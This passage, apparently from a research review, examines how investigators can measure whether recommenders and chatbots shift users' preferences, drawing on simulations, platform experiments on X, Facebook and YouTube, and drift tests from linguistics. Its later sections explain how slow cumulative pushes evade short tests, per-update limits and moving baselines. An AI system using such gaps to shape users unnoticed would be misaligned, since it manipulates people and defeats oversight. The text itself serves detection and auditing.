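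Carroll, Dragan and colleagues defend random slates as a practical substitute that at least stops the recommender from choosing the content. That defence is fair for a feed, but random output from a chatbot would be useless, so an investigator has to decide what people would use instead, which might be a search engine, a friend or another chatbot. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice but still consider it useful for theory. They argue that designers should be especially careful about influence where nobody can say what inaction would mean.

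Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, let the baseline depend on the setting. Minimal intervention may suit some systems, but for an educational one they suggest a human tutor. A student who learns algebra from a program ends up far from where they would be without teaching, but perhaps close to where a tutor would have brought them. With a tutor as the baseline, though, the investigator is testing whether the program influences students differently from a tutor, rather than whether it influences them at all.

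### Whether drift is a good standard

People drift into addictions and prejudices as well as into better-informed opinions. Kanwal and Tran accept a no-intervention baseline for limiting manipulation but consider it insufficient where people's existing course involves discrimination, addiction or violence. Suppose someone's friends would have drawn them into gambling and an assistant talks them out of it. The assistant appears to have a large influence because the person ends up far from where they would have drifted, while the friends' influence is not counted because it is part of the baseline. The same problem arises when a person uses two platforms that both shape their users, because each platform's influence is part of the baseline for measuring the other's.

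Satisfying the preferences a person would naturally have developed doesn't guarantee a good result either. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though poetry wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he never pursues it. An assistant trained to satisfy the preferences he would naturally have had would push him into poetry, because he would have valued it highly. Once he is a poet he hates it, but the training objective leaves out his new preferences. So an assistant trained to satisfy naturally drifted preferences can still move a person's actual preferences away from them.

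Carroll, Foote and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, under which a system must not change the natural course of preferences at all. In most of their examples, doing nothing is then the only optimal policy.

#### Harmless and welcome changes

If a recommender shows someone a film about owls and they take up birdwatching as a result, their preferences have moved away from natural drift, but few people would object. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues accept that their method will flag such cases. They use natural drift as one example of a safe change, reasoning that people who stay close to it are unlikely to be harmed much. They treat a large distance from it as a reason to investigate, and say that no list of safe changes is likely to be complete.

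*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) calls the reasoning behind this promising but the execution lacking. Some users want the changes a recommender causes, and the paper argues that the only way to tell welcome changes from manipulative ones is to learn users' meta-preferences, which are their preferences about how their preferences should change.

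The investigator then has to decide when to ask people about their meta-preferences. A successful manipulator may change the answers people give afterwards, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues warn that a system judged only by people's final preferences has a strong incentive to influence those preferences. Asking beforehand avoids that problem, but people can't always foresee which changes they will be glad of. Meta-preferences would help the investigator decide which flagged changes matter, but they don't replace the comparison with drift, because a welcome change may have happened without the recommender.

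Kanwal and Tran limit a system's influence by measuring, at each step, the gap between a person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline. They cap both the sum of these gaps and the size of each one. They present the cap on each gap as a way to control the speed of change, but a system could still create the largest permitted gap in one step and then maintain it.

Their use of expected preferences also misses some influence. Suppose a person's support for some policy would stay at 0.5 without the system, and the system moves it to 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. The expected value is still 0.5, so the gap is zero, even though the person's support is certain to change. The definition that Carroll, Foote and colleagues use compares whole distributions and would count this as influence.

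### Errors in the choice model

Every estimate in this method depends on the assumed link between preferences and choices. In the formula, β and u appear only as a product, so a user with strong preferences who chooses erratically can behave exactly like one with mild preferences who chooses consistently. If a recommender makes people more consistent and the investigator assumes that β hasn't changed, the estimated preferences will be stronger.

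Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable, because nobody could otherwise infer hidden preferences from choices alone. They note that earlier work on preference shifts assumed much more, namely the complete rules by which preferences change. When they ran the method with a moderately wrong choice model, the estimates stayed close to the best possible ones, though larger errors in the model made the estimates worse. An investigator can watch for such errors by checking how well the model predicts users' next choices, since better choice models predicted them better in their tests. This check can't distinguish between two models that predict the same choices from different preferences.

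People who try to steer their recommenders cause a different kind of error. The listener who gave a thumbs-up to a song he hated would appear in the records as liking it. Interviewees in *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) understood their recommenders well enough to predict their recommendations, and the paper suggests that such knowledge may change how people interact with recommenders. If users adopt new tactics in response to a new recommender, a model fitted to their old behaviour may wrongly infer a change of taste.

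Temporary states can look like changes of taste too. Someone who has just watched ten cooking videos may skip the eleventh and still love cooking. Carroll, Foote and colleagues note that methods for learning preferences from behaviour also pick up appetite, mood and mistaken beliefs, which is why they write about cognitive states instead of preferences. A far-sighted recommender and a random feed leave people sated with different things, so part of the distance between the preferences measured under each may disappear after a day's break.

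The method also models only one layer of preference, the one that drives the next click. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants from goals, sense of identity, and values. A person may watch more and more short clips while still wanting to be someone who reads novels. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues list the omission of long-term preferences as a limitation of their work.

### From simulated users to real ones

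Carroll, Dragan and colleagues built their simulator so that a far-sighted recommender would have an incentive to shift preferences and would do so. They acknowledge this and add that not every real setting will be like it. The 8.58 therefore shows that the measure responds to manipulation when manipulation is known to have occurred, but it is not an estimate of what any existing recommender does.

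The training data also helped the network predict natural drift. In half the simulated histories, the recommender showed the random feed's slate 80% of the time, so at least 40% of all slates came from the policy that defines natural drift. A commercial platform that seldom shows random content would have far less of this data, and the network would have to extrapolate to predict drift under a fully random feed.

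Later work has moved towards real data, but none of the following studies measures how far a recommender has shifted real people's preferences from their natural drift. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) observe that a recommender can raise engagement by understanding users better or by exploiting the limits of their rationality. Their benchmark compares how much algorithms manipulate users relative to their initial preferences, so it can't separate a recommender's influence from changes that would have happened anyway.

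*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) used Amazon book ratings to test whether the company's recommender had made it harder over the years for readers to change their preferences. Its measure of this difficulty, Barrier-to-Exit, rose significantly over time among the readers analyzed. But the ratings are a biased subset of the data the recommender uses, and the measure is new and may not capture what it is meant to. The trend is also hard to attribute to the recommender, since the books on sale and the people who rate them change along with the algorithm.

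*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) fits a model of choice to Netflix data and uses it to simulate what viewers would choose under different recommendations. It identifies an old difficulty in such models. A viewer who watches five crime dramas in a row may have acquired the taste from the first one, which would be influence, or may have had it all along, and the two possibilities produce similar records. The usual remedy is to include large, lasting differences in taste between viewers and attribute to past choices only the persistence that these differences can't explain. A model that allows for too little variety in taste will overstate how much each choice changes the viewer.

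*MEMOIR* (2026) measures drift directly in Amazon reviews. It divides each customer's history into periods and calculates how much the mix of product categories changes from one period to the next, how much the average rating varies, and what share of the items are new to that customer. It then averages the three measures and labels the top quarter of customers as high-drift, so a quarter would get that label however little anyone's tastes changed. People also seldom review the same product twice, so a high share of new items is weak evidence that their tastes have changed.

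The larger problem is that these customers were shopping on a site that recommends products, so their drift already includes whatever effect the recommender had on them. The reviews include no comparable customers who shopped without it, and more reviews of the same kind would measure the combined change more precisely without separating its causes. To separate them, an investigator needs people whose feeds differed for reasons unrelated to their tastes. The simplest way to get them is to assign feeds at random, but this has side effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how a platform also updates its model of users from their responses to the altered feed.

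## Comparisons on working platforms

An investigator can't undo users' past exposure to a recommender, but can replace all or part of the recommender and see what changes. Researchers have mainly used three replacements on working platforms. One is a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

| Replacement | What the investigator compares | What the difference estimates |
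|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Users with the platform's ranking and users with the chronological feed | The effect of the platform's ranking, given the accounts people already follow |
| Altered ranking | Users with the platform's ranking and users with a modified version | The effect of seeing more or less of certain kinds of post |
| Automated account | An account that repeats a real user's choices and one that follows recommendations | The effect of recommendations on what an account watches |

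Unlike the random recommender in the simulations, a chronological feed reflects the user's earlier choices, because the user picked the accounts.

### Chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and Bluesky

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. According to George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026) that the change had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

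The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook did not use its usual ranking for much of that time. Meta made 63 temporary changes to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report them. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

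The ranked feed's share of untrustworthy content was 59.1% of the chronological feed's. If the emergency changes reduced the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, it would otherwise have been about 78% of the chronological feed's (59.1/0.76). If they reduced it only from election day, for 51 of the 91 days, it would have been about 68%. The usual ranking would then have shown 22% to 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. These figures are only a guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, but they suggest that the emergency changes account for only part of the difference.

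There is no similar correction for the result on attitudes, because nobody knows how the usual ranking would have affected them. Bagchi and colleagues also warn that a company that knows researchers are studying it could change its algorithm to improve its image. An investigator who needs the platform's help has to tell the company about the test in advance.

Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the ranking themselves. Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. The researchers recruited 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds around the 2024 election. One feed was chronological, and another promoted posts that the researchers' algorithm predicted would get the most engagement. The university reports that the engagement feed increased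 moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. It also made users worse at judging social norms.

If the researchers kept the same ranking rule throughout, the jump from 37% to 80% came from changes in what people posted and reacted to. A change in a feed's content after an election is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm changed. This also applies to the 24% drop on Facebook, although the emergency changes there are documented.

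Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern on Twitter, before it became X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Compared with a chronological feed, Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified emotional posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. This result covers what users saw and how they reacted, but an investigator of shaping also has to find out whether their attitudes changed.

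### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which reordered posts and added some from accounts they didn't follow. This allowed Gauthier and colleagues to run an experiment without the company's help. They paid US users to keep to a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the study. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one, so random assignment produced four groups, one for each combination of starting feed and assigned feed.

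| | Stayed on chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Top policy priorities shared with Republicans (average) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

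Switching the algorithm on moved all three measures in a conservative direction. On an index of every question about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. The effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, as Democrats' views hardly changed.

Switching the algorithm off moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction, and this change could easily be due to chance. The margin of error was about 0.04, so the data rule out a reversal of 0.12. Neither switch significantly affected party identification or affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party).

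#### Why switching off did not restore the earlier views

Gauthier and colleagues collected the posts that participants would see in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed was about 20% more likely to show conservative posts, 27% more likely to show posts from political activists, and 58% less likely to show posts from news organisations. People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists.

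These new accounts altered the chronological feed too. By the end of the experiment, people who had switched the algorithm on would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. The two groups' feeds had not differed in this way beforehand. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change which types of account people followed.

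Suppose a user's opinion lies between 0 and 1 and moves 10% of the way towards the average opinion in their feed each week. The accounts the user originally followed average 0.5, while the algorithm shows posts averaging 0.7. Eventually, both the user's opinion and the average of the accounts they follow reach 0.7. If the user then switches to the chronological feed, their opinion stays at 0.7, so an investigator would measure no effect, although the algorithm has moved the user by 0.2. Even if the user had kept only the original accounts, their opinion would be about 0.6 seven weeks after the switch.

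Earlier shaping can therefore remain in the accounts a person follows and in their opinions. Switching the algorithm off tests whether it must keep running to maintain those opinions and follows. The test doesn't show what they would be if the person had never used the algorithm, so it can't provide a natural-drift baseline.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this persistence helps explain the lack of political effects on Facebook and Instagram. They cite a 2018 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook and became less polarised. Unlike people who switch to a chronological feed, people who leave a platform stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow.

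Participants had chosen their original feeds, which could also explain why switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects. Chronological users were older, had more education and used X more often. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for such differences, but they acknowledge that people who want more control over their feed might also react differently to what it shows them. A stronger test would switch the algorithm on for a random group of chronological users, then switch it off again after seven weeks. If the researchers also restored the original list of accounts followed for half of that group, they could measure how much of any lasting effect depended on the new accounts.

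The algorithm may also have influenced the chronological users. Many of them had probably used the algorithmic feed before, since it was the default. If it had already changed their views, the 0.12 could understate the algorithm's full effect on someone who had never encountered it.

### Changing the ranking

A chronological feed changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), the researchers changed only how often X users saw hostile political posts. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and reordered it in about three seconds. A language model checked every political post for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity, such as support for partisan violence, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four.

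The study had 1,256 participants and took place in the summer of 2024. Feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven days, one experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and a second added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged feed. Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 to 100.

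| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Change in warmth after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

The two experiments had about equal effects on warmth but changed exposure by very different amounts. Participants viewed about 158 posts a day, of which 10.6%, or roughly 17, were hostile before the intervention. The first experiment therefore removed about 15 hostile posts a day, and the second added about four. Posts that agreed with the participant's own politics may have had a stronger effect than the average hostile post. Chance could also explain the result, since both confidence intervals come close to zero.

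A demand effect is unlikely to explain the result, because 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made.

The experiment shows that hostile posts affect feelings about the other party. It doesn't measure how much X's own ranking affected those feelings, because the control groups kept that ranking. To estimate this, an investigator would also need to know how many more hostile posts people saw with X's ranking than they would have seen without it.

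In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. From September 2024 to February 2025, they compared the platforms' default rankings with five alternatives among 9,386 people. Two of the alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted toxic posts. Two replaced political posts, either with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties or with ones likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from credible sources.

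Together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. They expect the effect would be larger if platforms adopted such rankings, partly because the extension did not work on phones. The study lasted much longer than the one by Piccardi and colleagues, but the rankings also differed, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the effects build up over time.

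These rankings changed affective polarisation, while switching X's algorithm on or off did not. Piccardi and colleagues selected posts that they expected to affect feelings about the other party. X's algorithm changed the amounts of news, entertainment and activism together, and some of these changes may have cancelled out. A null result for one outcome therefore doesn't rule out an influence on another.

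A browser extension also lets researchers work without a platform's permission. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from a research centre at New York University, explains that testing a platform's features usually requires its collaboration, which researchers rarely get. But an extension starts from the posts the platform sends, even if it then adds or removes some, so the platform's own ranking still influences every group.

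### Automated accounts on YouTube

When someone watches many extreme videos, it is hard to tell how much comes from YouTube's recommendations and how much from the viewer's own choices. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a US panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos.

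For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. The first bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The second always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third picked a sidebar recommendation at random, and the fourth picked one at random from the homepage. With repetitions, the experiment produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

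On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that repeated the person's choices. The gap was small for centrist viewers and larger for far-right ones. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened it by 0.002 to 0.003 on a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08, so twenty such videos widened it by at least half a standard deviation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing depends mostly on people's preferences and that recommendations, if anything, moderate it.

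That conclusion is sound for what YouTube offered an account with a given history, at least in early 2023, but it is weaker as a claim about where the preferences came from. The real viewers made their choices while YouTube was recommending videos to them. If its recommendations had earlier given someone a taste for far-right videos, this method would count that taste as the viewer's own.

Bots also have no opinions to change. The recommender can adapt to a bot, but the bot keeps to its rule, so the experiment captures only one direction of the influence between a recommender and a person. It can show whether recommendations are moderate or extreme, but not what a person would want next after watching them.

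Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adapt in a second experiment. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist viewer's. On average, far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed their decline there. The recommendations may therefore return to normal long before a person does. On X, the list of followed accounts preserved part of the earlier influence. Hosseinmardi and colleagues partly checked for a similar effect by having some bots subscribe to the channels that the most far-right viewers watched most, and their main result hardly changed.

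The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. They spent half as long as the real viewers on each video and each pause, up to 10 minutes per video and 20 minutes per pause. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that this mattered, but they can't rule out a different result at normal speed.

### Simulations, platforms and purpose

Changing a feed can change the people who use it, both in the experiments on X and in the simulations by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues. The experiments also support the decision to estimate users' initial preferences instead of starting from their current ones, because current opinions and lists of accounts on X already contained some of the algorithm's influence.

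The effects in the simulation and on working platforms differ greatly in size. The far-sighted recommender in the simulation led users to choose items they would otherwise have disliked, while seven weeks of X's algorithm moved opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. Using a penalty to reduce the simulated recommender's influence also lowered engagement by about 30%, whereas the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 on X. These rankings changed feeds much less than the penalty changed the simulated recommender, so removing a platform's influence could reduce engagement more than they did.

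The direction can differ too. The simulated recommender shifted users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, but YouTube's recommendations were more moderate than what its most partisan viewers chose for themselves. These results don't contradict each other, because the simulation assumed that users come to prefer what they expect to see, and the bots used to study YouTube had no preferences that could change.

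None of the platform experiments can establish why a recommender has its effect. X's algorithm may promote conservative posts because they get more engagement. Posts in its algorithmic feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Training may also have favoured versions of the algorithm that changed users in ways that kept them on the platform, or someone at the company may have wanted to promote conservative views. Any of these could have produced the same differences between the groups in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. They note that other researchers had found a preference for right-wing content in Twitter's algorithm well before Elon Musk bought the company. So his views are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though they could have contributed by 2023.

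An investigator would need the company's documents, the training objective, or versions of the algorithm trained with short and long horizons to choose between these explanations. Even the training objective may not match what anyone wants. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, analysed the values expressed in the feeds of 715 US users of X. They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values that users say they hold.

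## Change too slow for a short comparison

Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feeds for a week, and Gauthier and colleagues for about seven. An agent that shifts people's preferences slightly each day could change them a great deal over several years. The shift could still be almost undetectable in a test this short, because preferences also fluctuate for unrelated reasons.

### How long a small push stays hidden

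Suppose a person's preference, measured on an open-ended scale, changes at each step by a constant push d from the agent plus a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation s. After t steps the pushes add up to dt. The random amounts partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only s√t. The ratio of the agent's effect to the noise is therefore

dt / (s√t) = d√t / s

If d = 0.01 and s = 0.2, the ratio is 0.05 after one step and 0.5 after 100. It reaches 2, a common threshold for statistical evidence, after 1,600 steps, which is more than four years if each step is a day. By then the agent has moved the person by 16, or 80 times the standard deviation of a single random step. An investigator would still detect the agent's influence only about half the time, because the noise is as likely to reduce the measured effect as to increase it. Detecting it 80% of the time takes a ratio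 of about 2.8, which is reached after about 3,100 steps.

Pooling people makes the wait much shorter. If 10,000 people receive the same push and their noise is independent, the noise in their average is 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002 per step, and the ratio is 5 after one step. A platform's analysts could therefore detect the push in a day, while a single user would need years.

But people also react to the same news, holidays and fashions. If these shared events add noise of 0.02 per step, the noise in the average is about 0.0201 per step, and the ratio reaches 2 only after about 16 steps. Adding more people doesn't shorten this, because the same events move everyone's preferences. The events also affect a randomly assigned comparison group, so they cancel out in the difference between the groups. If 5,000 people receive the push and 5,000 do not, that difference has noise of 0.004 per step, and the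 ratio is 2.5 after one step.

These figures assume that nothing pulls a preference back toward its usual level. If it instead returns 10% of the way at every step, the push of 0.01 shifts it by 0.1 at most, while the noise levels off at about 0.46. A single day's measurement would then never be enough to detect the push in one person. An investigator who knows the usual level would have to average many measurements, and the ratio would again grow roughly as d√t/s.

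### Experiments that end before the effect builds up

Companies test thousands of changes a year, but seldom for long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who said that tests typically last between three days and three months. They also said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect approaches that size exponentially, a one-week test measures about 15% of the eventual effect and a two-week test about 28%.

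Some effects even change direction. Sigerson and colleagues collected these cases from earlier publications and an internal Facebook document:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking | Activity was higher by most measures after a month | Activity was lower after two years |
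| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time was up after three months |

A slow change in users' expectations would fit all three cases. Researchers at Bing observed something like this when they deliberately made search results less relevant. Users first worked harder to find what they wanted, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

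The workshop participants nevertheless considered such reversals rare and thought the published record makes them look more common than they are because they are interesting to read about. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months led to the same decision 95% of the time. This is more reassuring for a company deciding whether to launch a feature than for someone investigating shaping, because an effect can keep its direction and still grow. In an experiment at the radio service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between two months and a year. The Netflix review stopped at two months, and all these tests measured use or revenue, not what people had come to want or believe.

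Extrapolating a long-term effect takes less time than waiting for it. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, 2026) proposes combining estimates from several cohorts of users in a short test, then fitting a decay curve to predict where the effect will settle. The prediction depends heavily on the assumed curve. An effect that keeps growing by 0.01 a day reaches 0.07 after a week and 3.65 after a year. One that starts at the same rate but levels off, with a half-life of 30 days, reaches 0.065 after a week and 0.43 after a year. A week of noisy data could hardly separate them. If users are still learning when a test is due to end, *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) usually recommends running it for longer. It also warns that seasonal changes can distort estimates of that learning.

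### Limits on each step and baselines that move

A regulator might rule that no update to a recommender may shift its users by more than 0.01, but this would not limit the total shift. A company could obey the rule at every update and still move users by 1 after 100 updates and by 10 after 1,000.

Statisticians who study drug trials call this problem bio-creep. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software that a manufacturer keeps updating. They scored each version on sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 0.05 worse on the other.

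In one scenario, each proposed version was 0.025 worse on one measure and 0.0125 better on the other, and the manufacturer alternated which measure got worse, so every two updates lowered both by 0.0125. In another scenario, the proposals improved at first, then alternated between periods of decline and improvement. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version.

| Approval rule | Steady deterioration | Improvement, then ups and downs |
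|---|---|---|
| Allow no updates | 0.788 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Compare with the first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| Compare with every approved version, and control errors across all tests | 0.778 | 0.799 |

When the proposals steadily deteriorated, comparing each one with the last approved version led to a total loss of 0.073, more than the rule allowed for any single update. Comparing with the first version prevented most of this loss. But in the other scenario, the software became much better than the first version, so later versions could get worse and still pass. The strictest rule worked in both scenarios but was slower to accept good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 0.753 over the whole run under the strictest rule and 0.771 under comparison with the last approved version.

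The same arithmetic applies to recommenders, although no one in these simulations was learning from the software. A company that tests each new version of its recommender only against the current one is using the rule that let the software deteriorate.

A baseline can also move because the people in it have changed. Suppose an agent shifts all its users by 0.01 a day, and an investigator re-estimates the baseline from those users every 30 days. The measured shift never exceeds 0.3, although the users move by 3.65 in a year. Any measure that compares each period with the previous one has this weakness, including the one *MEMOIR* applies to Amazon reviews. A detector that flags people outside the normal range has it too, if the agent has gradually shifted the people who define that range.

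To avoid this, an investigator can record the baseline before the agent begins and never update it. For most recommenders, that would require data from years ago, which may not exist. The investigator would also be counting natural drift as the agent's effect, as in any comparison with initial preferences.

### Random drift in the history of English

Linguists have to study slow change without a comparison group because nobody can rerun the history of English. Some test whether a change has a more consistent direction than random drift would produce. In random drift, speakers copy the forms they happen to hear and prefer none of them. Natural drift is different because it can have a direction, as when someone steadily loses interest in a childhood hobby.

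Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016) applied such a test to grammar in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, an early version of a 2017 *Nature* paper. They counted regular and irregular past-tense forms, such as "sneaked" and "snuck", of 36 verbs in American texts from 1810 to 2009. They divided the texts into periods and calculated each form's share in each period.

They then used the frequency increment test, which Feder and colleagues introduced for genetic data in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (2013). If v₁ is a form's share in one period and v₂ its share in the next, Δt years later, the test rescales the change to

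Y = (v₂ − v₁) / √(2 · v₁ · (1 − v₁) · Δt)

The denominator is there because chance moves a share furthest when both forms are common and a lot of time has passed. A rise from 50% to 60% over 20 years gives Y = 0.032, while a rise from 10% to 20% gives 0.053. Under random drift the values of Y average zero. With L such values, whose mean is Ȳ and standard deviation S, the test calculates

t = Ȳ√L / S

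This is the ratio d√t/s again, with the push and the noise estimated from the data. With ten values, Ȳ must be at least about 0.7 standard deviations from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Six of the 36 verbs passed that threshold. Four were moving towards the irregular form, including "snuck" and "lit", and two towards the regular form. Chance alone would produce about two such results among 36 verbs. For "burned" and "spilled", which earlier researchers had described as becoming regular, the test could not rule out random drift. Ahern and colleagues also showed that random drift can produce an S-shaped curve, in which change is slow, then fast, then slow again. Linguists had often taken this curve as a sign that speakers favoured one form.

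#### How the choice of periods changes the answer

*Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with 13 ways of dividing the texts into periods, known as binning. Under most divisions, three to seven verbs passed the threshold, so the overall result held, but they weren't always the same verbs. Only "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" passed under most divisions. "Sneak" passed under almost every division that put similar numbers of examples in each period, but under none that used periods of equal length.

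They also simulated pure random drift. Without binning, the test gave false positives at about the expected rate of 5%. Binning the data into fewer, longer periods raised that rate, presumably because it smoothed out the noise. The test could also miss real changes. In one artificial example, the complete series gave a p-value of 0.02, but neither end alone contained enough data to rule out drift. In another, a form became more common and then less common, and the test did not rule out drift.

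An investigator studying a recommender also has to choose whether to bin the data by day, week or month. One who tries several and reports only the most striking result could make random fluctuation look like the recommender's influence. Karjus and colleagues recommend describing how the data were binned and reporting whether other choices change the result.

A better method removes only part of the problem. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that does not require the changes to follow a normal distribution. That assumption failed in 28% of the paper's results with the older test. The new method's answers still varied with the length of the periods, and the paper concludes that some changes are inherently hard to classify.

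The frequency increment test also assumes that the amount of noise stays constant. Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, dropped this assumption by using other, independent genes to measure how strong random drift was in each period. An investigator studying a recommender might measure drift using topics the recommender has no reason to promote, as long as promoting another topic doesn't take attention away from these.

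#### Direction without a known cause

Rejecting random drift establishes that something favoured one linguistic form, but not what. The cause could be ease of pronunciation, prestige, a schoolbook or a government. Similarly, a steady rise in people's taste for short videos could come from a recommender, faster phones or friends who already watch them. The test would reject random drift in all these cases, and also when natural drift has a direction.

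Guerrero Montero and colleagues also studied an open attempt to direct change. The Real Academia Española, which sets the standard for Spanish, reformed the language's spelling in 1763, 1815 and 1881. The researchers tracked five groups of affected words and looked for the date when the pressure on the old spelling changed. In every group, their method found a date within 12 years of the reform, without using any information about the reforms.

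In two of the five groups, however, the old spelling was already disappearing before the academy acted, and the estimated pressure against it was weaker afterwards. An investigator who saw only the new rule and the vanishing spelling would have given the academy too much credit. The evidence of the academy's influence is much better for words that lost an accent in 1881. Their old spelling had been gaining ground, but the estimated pressure went from +0.13 before the reform to −0.53 after it. A reversal when the suspected shaper acts is stronger evidence of its influence than a steady trend in the direction it wanted.

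### Long-term holdouts and cumulative monitoring

A long-term holdout is a randomly chosen group that keeps the old version of a system for months or years while everyone else gets the new one. This gives a small effect time to accumulate, and events that affect both groups largely cancel out in the comparison. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, estimates from observational methods were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

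During a holdout, engineers have to maintain the old version, and its users miss any improvements. The new version also rarely stays the same for two years, so the final difference reflects a series of changes and may not show which one mattered. An algorithm that trains on data from both groups can carry the influence of one into the other, as can contact between their members. If the old version was already shaping its users, the holdout measures only what the new one added.

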